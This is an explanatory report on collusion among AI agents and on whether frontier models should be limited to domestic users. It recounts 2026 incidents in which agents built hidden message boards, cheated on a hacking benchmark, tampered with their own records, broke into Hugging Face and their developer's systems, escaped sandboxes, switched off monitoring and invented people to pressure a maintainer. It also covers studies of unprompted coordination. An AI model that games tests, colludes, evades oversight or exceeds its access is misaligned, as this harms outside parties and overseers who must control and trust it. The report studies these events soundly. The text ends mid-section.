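# Collusion among AI agents and the case for limiting frontier models to domestic users

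## What are agent collusion and domestic-only access?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In July, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI, another American developer, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after finding a way to message one another that OpenAI had not intended.

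Agent collusion means AI agents working together against the people or rules they are meant to serve. Domestic-only access is a government rule that reserves an AI model for a country's own nationals, residents or organisations. The American order lasted 18 days, until the Commerce Department ended it on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Whether the July attack supports bringing back such an order depends on what kind of danger the agents posed and whom an access rule keeps out.

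### Agents, swarms and sandboxes

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, that works towards a goal over many steps. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that an agent does this with little or no human oversight and can delegate tasks to other agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, reserve the term for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledge that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. For example, a program that books a train ticket, finds the train cancelled and books another is an agent, while a chatbot that answers a question about train times is not.

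Software is easy to copy, so whoever can run one agent can often run a thousand. An agent swarm is many agents that run at the same time and influence one another, whether or not anyone designed them as a group. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as one whose agents may interact through direct communication or by changing a shared environment. Two agents with access to the same folder can therefore form a small swarm if one leaves a file there and the other reads it, even if nobody gave them a way to talk.

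Developers try to prevent this with a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems and other agents. Sandboxes usually have some opening, because an agent that can reach nothing can do little useful work. In July, OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but installed software from the same internal store, and they used that store as a message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had let outside researchers from METR study the attack.

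### How people reach a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model can lose this label within months as more capable models are released.

Most people use such a model through its developer's website, app or application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch how people use it and adjust its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block harmful uses). The developer can also switch the model off, as Anthropic did for every customer on the day the order arrived. Some people use a model this way without choosing to. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in its guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that office tools and automated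 workflows may pass requests to a frontier model in the background.

A trusted access programme is narrower. The developer, sometimes together with a government, vets users or organisations and gives the model only to those that pass. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic mostly restricted it to vetted organisations, as the German broadcaster DW reported that June.

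The remaining route is to download the model, which is possible if the developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it or see what people do with it. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

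### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of agent groups into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives overlap.

Miscoordination happens when agents share an objective but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which cars pull to the left. Both copies were trying to clear the road, and either rule would have worked if both had followed it. They failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

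In conflict, the agents have different objectives and reach an outcome that leaves at least one of them worse off than necessary without benefiting the others. The paper gives the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everyone has one, nobody can book a table. The paper also cites a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best models of 2024 kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

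Collusion differs from the other failures because the cooperation itself is the problem. It occurs when someone was relying on the agents to compete or act independently. Markets are the standard example, because buyers depend on sellers undercutting one another. In AI safety, several methods for controlling powerful models use one model to check another's work, and the check is worthless if the two cooperate.

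Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect this of conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want. More capable agents may make these failures worse, since less capable agents are bad at colluding.

### Kinds of coordination

Coordination among AI agents is unsanctioned when they communicate or divide work in a way that their developer or operator did not intend. If a company sets up one agent to plan a piece of software and five others to write it, their coordination is intended. The difference is like that between students dividing up a group project, as their teacher intended, and students passing notes during an exam. Both groups may show the same skills, but the exam is only meaningful if students work alone.

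Unsanctioned coordination is not always collusion. Most of the traffic on the July message board was about ways to cheat on a test, but METR also found agents there helping one another reach the solutions the test's designers wanted. Those agents were doing the work OpenAI had assigned, but their help broke the isolation between them, so the test no longer measured what each could do alone. Collusion can also occur when every channel is authorised. For example, two purchasing agents that are supposed to negotiate with each other might agree on terms that suit them both but cheat one of their owners.

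Economists and lawyers also distinguish explicit from tacit collusion. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If the owners agree by phone to charge ten cents more, they collude explicitly. If they never speak, but each has learned that the other matches any price cut within the hour, both may keep their prices high anyway, which is tacit collusion. Something close to this seems to have happened in Germany, where many petrol stations adopted self-adjusting pricing software from 2017. Research by Assad and colleagues, as reported by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations.

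The old categories fit AI agents imperfectly. Human price-fixers intend to fix prices, but it is hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading program, and competition law may not cover what it does. Whether the parties communicated is also a less decisive test for AI agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents can behave alike because of a common cause. Copies of one model have a very large common cause, so they may make the same move at the same moment without ever having communicated or observed each other.

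Price-fixers also have a reason to betray one another, since each would gain by secretly undercutting the rest. Agents may have no such reason. Hammond and colleagues count it as collusion when agents that already share interests cooperate in a way people do not want, and they call such agents jointly misaligned. The July attack is closer to this than to the petrol station case. Many of the agents had received tasks they could not complete honestly, and a general way to fool the scoring system would have helped all of them.

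### Nationality, location and vetting

An access rule can define "domestic" in several ways, and the definition affects who loses access to the model. For example, it could determine whether a French engineer who lives and works in California on a temporary visa keeps access.

A rule based on nationality shuts this engineer out. The June order applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). That reach rests on the legal idea of a deemed export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, so demonstrating it to a French citizen in San Francisco can count as an export to France. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes that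 typing a question to a model amounts to such a release. Export rules also don't treat every noncitizen as foreign. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide to these rules for the university's staff, a "US person" generally includes permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people with asylum. The engineer would therefore gain access on receiving a green card, without any change of citizenship.

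Under a rule based on location, the engineer could use the model in California but not on a visit to Lyon, and an American colleague on the same trip would lose access too. The June order combined both principles, since it covered sending the models out of the country as well as releasing them to foreign nationals.

Vetting bases access on whether the user, or more often the user's employer, has been checked. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The French engineer can therefore use the model if employed by one of them, whatever the visa, while an American at a start-up that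 is not on the list cannot.

| Person | Rule by nationality | Rule by location | Rule by vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| French engineer in California on a work visa | No access | Access | Access if the employer is on the list |
| The same engineer with a green card | Access | Access | Access if the employer is on the list |
| The same engineer, still on a work visa, visiting Lyon | No access | No access | Depends on the programme's terms |
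| American engineer living in Lyon | Access | No access | Depends on the programme's terms |

The rules also differ in what a developer has to know about its users. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their nationality. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic told customers that it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, which is why an order aimed at them also cut off Americans.

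American policy had not settled on one of these principles by the autumn. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not yet published its framework for frontier models, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered or whether it ruled out sharing them with other governments.

### Misuse and unsanctioned coordination

Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, in which a person sets out to cause harm, from malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. Someone who tricks a model into writing attack code and then breaks into a hospital's computers is using the model maliciously. Unsanctioned coordination among agents is a malfunction in this sense, and it can happen when everyone involved means well.

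The number of agents does not determine which of the two has occurred. If a criminal sends a hundred agents against a bank and they coordinate exactly as he wishes, that is misuse, and the attack would not happen without him. The attack on Hugging Face happened without any such ill-intentioned person. OpenAI had started the agents on a test of their hacking skills, and they went on to attack an outside company even though, as METR found, they acknowledged in their reasoning that this was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal research prototype that the company did not plan to release, so the agents did not depend on a product that outsiders could buy.

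As far as anyone outside the government could tell, the June order responded to a fear of misuse. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, and replied that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor software flaws, all of which were already known and could be found by other public models. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, describes a more serious concern, that the technique unlocked the ability to find unknown flaws and write working code to exploit them. In both accounts the danger is a hostile user, but they differ on how much that user could have gained.

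Real incidents may combine the two risks. A criminal's agents could start cooperating with a stranger's agents unasked, which would be both misuse and unsanctioned coordination. But only misuse starts with a user's decision, and an access rule works by deciding which people may use a model. The policy question is which of these risks a rule about the user's nationality affects, and in particular whether it does anything about agents that coordinate without being asked.

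## What did OpenAI's agents do together in 2026?

OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages two months before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI published a detailed account of the events on 26 August. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published another the same day. The three had studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices.

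### The first messages

On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete. The spreadsheet depended on files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way to complete it and tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, the internal store from which OpenAI's agents installed software. The attempt failed but left a file in the store.

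Four days later, another agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking anyone who found the file to upload it. By 13 May other agents had come across such notes and were adding their own. They did not need to hack anything, because the shared login OpenAI had given them to install software also let them write files.

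The notes soon helped agents with hacking as well. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at about the same time.

More warnings followed. On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's staff to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic brought the store down, and the staff who investigated found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. Agents had done so on 26 June. OpenAI took the store offline, built a new one, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the message board existed or that communication between agents mattered.

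### A test that many agents could not pass

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each, an agent receives a piece of software with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to break in. To prove success, it retrieves a "flag", an arbitrary piece of data hidden inside. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw does not allow a break-in. In OpenAI's own tests, there were 198 tasks that no model had ever solved.

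OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and let some of them run for days. It switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents' sandboxes shared a software store where agents could see one another's activity, so an agent that searched the store for a way to cheat could see that other agents were there too.

One such agent, which later named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, discovered that it could create folders in the store. After several more hours of work, it concluded that its task was impossible because the program threw away the only output that the flaw could affect. It then created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Other agents saw the folder and replied by creating their own. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its reasoning, the text that a model produces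 before it acts.

Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR. The participants were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, mostly ones that were stuck. OpenAI found that the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

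### Dividing the work

The agents nearly solved their problem on the first night. Within an hour of the first message, one agent proposed a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed that it worked. They could have submitted flags calculated this way and received full marks.

The agents held back because they mistakenly expected a second model to read the record of each run and check that the agent had used the specified flaw. They had concluded this from reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, but METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check. Much of what the agents did over the next four days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past the check they expected. They also believed it would fail any agent that had ever seen its flag through the shortcut, and they called such agents "poisoned".

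About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to the new agent, which became the board's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active, and the recipients often handed parts of the work to other agents. METR's investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

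Most of these assignments were about making a false success look real. In one project, agents built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to break into and tried to have them substituted for the originals. They built many of these, but METR never saw a substitution succeed. Agents also tampered with some records of their own actions. METR detected small-scale tampering of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it studied.

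The group developed rules as it grew. Agents claimed ownership of shared resources and posted HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a plan. Some set up mailboxes. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys and sent 429 signed messages that others could check. These rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Another asked others to wait but found that someone had overwritten its work anyway.

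Even so, METR's investigators concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with a very long time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began as a search for clues about the scoring system. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another model's attempts at a related hacking test. It asked the board whether anyone had a login. The next morning an agent found working login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and posted them for everyone.

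Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers return private files when they processed it. A second agent reproduced the trick and shared it, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects. METR counted 533 agents active on the board in this period, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack, up from about 20% before the trick was confirmed. About 700 agents took part over the whole attack.

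That afternoon an agent got Hugging Face's servers to run its commands. It became one of several coordinators who assigned other agents to separate "lanes" of the attack. The coordinator of the earlier projects had a smaller role. It sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's computers and those running the test, and it appears to have lost interest when they found none.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's internal research prototype. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to the public, though the tested version had reduced safeguards.

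OpenAI gives the fullest account of the damage. Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained keys to the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but it never reached the live service.

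Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that the attack affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running and used it as a base for the attack. They stored stolen material in an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

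At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the board's agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the attack lost most of its force. METR's investigators suspect that some external process stopped these agents, but do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. It did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, and told the public a day later.

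### Inside OpenAI's own systems

OpenAI made that connection because agents had by then broken into its own infrastructure. On 13 July, as the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents stole a key that let them create administrator accounts in the rebuilt software store. They left copies of the key material in a part of the store that any agent could read.

On 19 July agents in a separate test found this material. They ran on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra. They used the key to make themselves administrators without repeating the break-in. That day agents also escaped onto the machine that ran the store and took control of the group of machines it belonged to. They read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created public gateways that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal network to the internet.

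A monitoring tool issued an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began to stop the test about five and a half hours later. They removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages.

OpenAI treats these events as separate from the attack on Hugging Face because they did not contribute to it. They show that agents can help one another without running at the same time. The agents that stole the key had no contact with those that used it six days later, so shutting down the first group would not have been enough without also finding and removing what it had left behind.

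### What the agents were after

The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of why they joined. METR used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
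| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR inferred that the main aim for about 60 of the 100 was to understand the scoring system, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI and Hugging Face instead describe the attack as a search for answers. In both accounts, the agents broke into a company to cheat on a test, and the accounts differ less than they seem to because most of the agents had both motives. METR's investigators acknowledge that they often found the two motives hard to tell apart and had no time to check the classification closely.

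Only 21 agents cited helping others as a reason for joining, but agents often helped one another. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR's investigators saw little sign of agents taking from the board without contributing.

Some agents went further and risked their own task. Early on 9 July, for example, agents on the board wanted to know what caused an agent's computing environment to restart. One agent urged another to try to trigger a restart, although the attempt could cause an unrecoverable crash. The second agent agreed, and its record ends right after the attempt. The others waited, then posted that the damage was permanent and that nobody should repeat the test.

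Later the coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to run such experiments. One recruit still had a very large budget and hesitated to end its run early, but agreed after other agents told it "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW".

The agents often weighed what they stood to lose or gain, even in episodes that read like heroism. The reluctant recruit believed that it was already poisoned and so had little chance of passing. "Our own utility maybe already near zero", it reasoned. Another agent devised one of these experiments and prepared to run it on itself. It then decided that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit, and called the experiment off minutes before it finished.

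The agents rarely stopped, even when they knew the attack fell outside their task. One explained, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR's investigators describe one agent that saw that another agent had probably uploaded harmful datasets to Hugging Face. It judged this to be malicious and refused to join. Up to a tenth of the 533 active agents did not join. Others among them may also have refused, but some may have been busy or about to finish.

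A few agents set themselves limits while taking part. One kept using stolen logins but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Another had access to someone's email login and asked the board whether it could write to a dataset's owner. A third vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed. Agents on the board could therefore restrain each other as well as draw each other in.

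No agent told a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to report, although they had not looked for one.

### The German wiki

Nine days after the two reports came out, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers reported a second case in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a small, 25-year-old German wiki that people had edited only about 20 times in the past decade.

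The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. They had plenty of time for the first question and very little for the later ones, which they could not see in advance. They could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. On 24 May one of them managed to write to the wiki, and agents began posting lists of useful links.

By 16 June the agents were addressing one another directly and trading answers. A volunteer administrator had started to delete their pages. On 19 June an agent noticed that the deletions went in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ. The next day an agent posted a way around the sandbox's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. The posts stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few at the start of July.

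The agents described themselves as OpenAI agents. About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Neither fact proves the agents were OpenAI's, since models can be wrong about who made them and anyone can rent space on Azure. Stronger evidence is that internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, the day before the posts stopped. Another 33 such addresses visited on 26 June.

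An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that attack. According to Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board*, Reuters' sources said OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it.

Based on the timing, Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably shut the agents down. They could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing. They could read the agents' posts but not their reasoning, which OpenAI holds, so they know less about motives than METR does about the July attack. They also believe this was probably a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because the tasks were different and the posts had almost ended before the July test began.

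Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported the following week that volunteers were still finding new sites where agents had gathered. Fortune (2026) reported 12 more websites, but said only that the agents on them "seemingly" came from OpenAI.

### How reliable is the record?

Most of what the public knows about the July attack comes from OpenAI or from people OpenAI let in. METR's investigators spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions. It could also remove any non-public information from their report. The private version had over a hundred word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published report, which paraphrases the rest. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions,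 except where they note it.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators stand by their findings, but METR acknowledges in a footnote that they worried a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

Their access improved. On the first visit they worked with fewer than 300 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated contained about 30% of the relevant activity. By the third visit they had about 1,300, which they believe cover a little over 90%.

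The investigators could not read all of this in six days because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attacking agents. Sol made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They found no case of it lying but could not rule it out. The figure of 700 attackers and the table of motives depend on Sol's judgement, so these problems affect them more than the message totals, which come from simple text searches that are easy to check.

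The most serious objection to the investigation is that its terms excluded the question of whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern. The wiki case suggests that it was, and outsiders discovered that case without OpenAI's help. Von Arx and colleagues point out that neither of the August reports explicitly mentions the wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who has campaigned for AI regulation, asked whether this showed that disclosure should be mandatory. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since dismissed OpenAI's public statements about the attack as "self-serving".

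### The lawsuit and later disclosures

In August, before the wiki came to light, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

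California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta argues that this broke California's law against unfair business practices and made OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with the rights of a whole community. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices, give up any profits it made from them, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation.

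OpenAI's own timeline gives the claim of foreseeability some support. Staff had seen agents using a message board in May and again in June, and the June case involved ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI restarted on 7 July. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

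The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's summary. The total does not show how many of the incidents were serious or involved agents working together.

Bonta also cites a research report OpenAI published in November, which found that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

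## Do agents from other developers, and mixed groups, coordinate too?

OpenAI responded to the California lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab has the same problem, and the evidence partly supports this. Agents running on Anthropic's and Google's models have shared ways around the rules with one another, and in experiments, models from five developers have posted messages without being told to. All of these cases were much smaller than the July attack. Models from the same company often differ as much as models from rival companies.

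### Mythos 5 in a British test

About two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, agents in a British government test began to target strangers on the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking skills. It tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

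On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

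Most of the actions in these numbers belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

That agent broke rules on its own, but AISI also found agents coordinating. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It left instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent had published its own GitHub login details for this purpose. The later agents probably ran on Mythos 5 too, given how many of the ten runs used that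 model.

This coordination was unsanctioned, since AISI was assessing each agent separately. It resembles the German wiki more than the July message board, because one agent left notes in a public place for later agents, and a few of them read them.

AISI's own set-up was partly responsible. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could only solve the challenge by going outside it. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. It is unclear how far the agents understood what they were doing. One reasoned that GitHub was probably real, but seems to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the test.

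Rule-breaking by single agents is not limited to one company's models. A week before the incident, AISI announced that every model it had tested tried to cheat in its hacking tests at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counted as cheating any out-of-scope or prohibited action that an agent took to achieve its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests. A model that cheats alone may not cheat together with others, and measuring that takes a different kind of experiment.

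### Which models talk to each other unasked

The broadest comparison so far, published on 30 November, is *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026). It tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Five copies of one model worked at the same time, each in a private workspace. Each copy had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions and could try only eight inputs per function before submitting its answer. All five had the same functions, so they could gain by pooling their results, but nobody told them this. The prompt mentioned that a shared message board was available, but did not mention other agents or include a request to post.

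Over ten runs, groups of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted an average of about 35 messages per run. Google's Gemini 4 Argon posted 29, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol posted 28, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 posted about five. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and three other Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) posted none.

Google's Argon gained the most from the board. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, its average score rose from 0.63 without the board to 0.94 with it, while Sol and Astra gained about 0.1 each. In one closely examined run, an Argon agent asked the others to "please HOLD your queries" until it had shared some first results. They waited, then divided up the remaining tries. Astra agents in the same situation used most of their tries before they compared findings. Fable agents mostly solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end, which the others seldom read.

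Eichhorn and colleagues then removed the board and ran a test closer to the July events. They hid a note in a shared folder, supposedly from another agent, asking for data. The prompt mentioned neither the folder nor any other agents. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in the folder in every run in which they had four or eight tries per function. Fable agents rarely did, and some reasoned that the request was irrelevant or might be untrustworthy. Luna agents never replied in 30 runs, although 149 of the 150 agents saw the note. When the folder was empty, no agent started a conversation. This part of the study tested only four OpenAI models and Fable, so it doesn't show what Argon would have done.

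None of this was collusion, because the agents had not been told to work alone and sharing data harmed nobody. The study measures agents' readiness to communicate, which they would also need in order to collude.

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave the agents even less of a hint. They ran groups of four copies of one model and gave each copy a short arithmetic task. Two of the four held different halves of the same calculation, so neither could finish without a number that only the other could work out. Each agent could save notes in a store that the prompt described as part of its own workspace, but all four shared it. The researchers counted a group as coordinating if any agent read a note that another had written. A second researcher then rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without seeing the first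 results.

| Model | Developer | Groups that coordinated | In the repeat experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 50 of 50 | Too few valid runs |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 |
| GPT-5 nano | OpenAI | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
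| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The models differed mainly in whether they wrote down their half of the answer. As a result, OpenAI's models appeared to coordinate, Google's did not, and Anthropic's were split. But when the researchers put the missing number in the store beforehand, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash found and used it every time. The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the model. The prompt told agents to check their workspace again before submitting, and without that instruction Astra's result fell from 50 groups out of 50 to 1.

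Calling this collusion, or even communication, would be a stretch. Nothing marked a note as another agent's, so an agent may simply have used a number it found in what it took to be its own files.

### Cheating in a swarm of Google agents

Gemini 3.1 Pro never coordinated in that experiment, but in a Google DeepMind study it posted messages, copied other agents' tricks and organised protests. tbreak dates the paper to 3 September. The researchers wanted to see how a large group collaborates, not whether it would cheat, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

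They gave 100 agents a shared set of 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to open questions, and a program that checked proofs. The agents could send private messages and post on a public board, and every accepted proof appeared in a shared library. In the prompt, they warned the agents that any attempt to bypass the checker would earn no credit.

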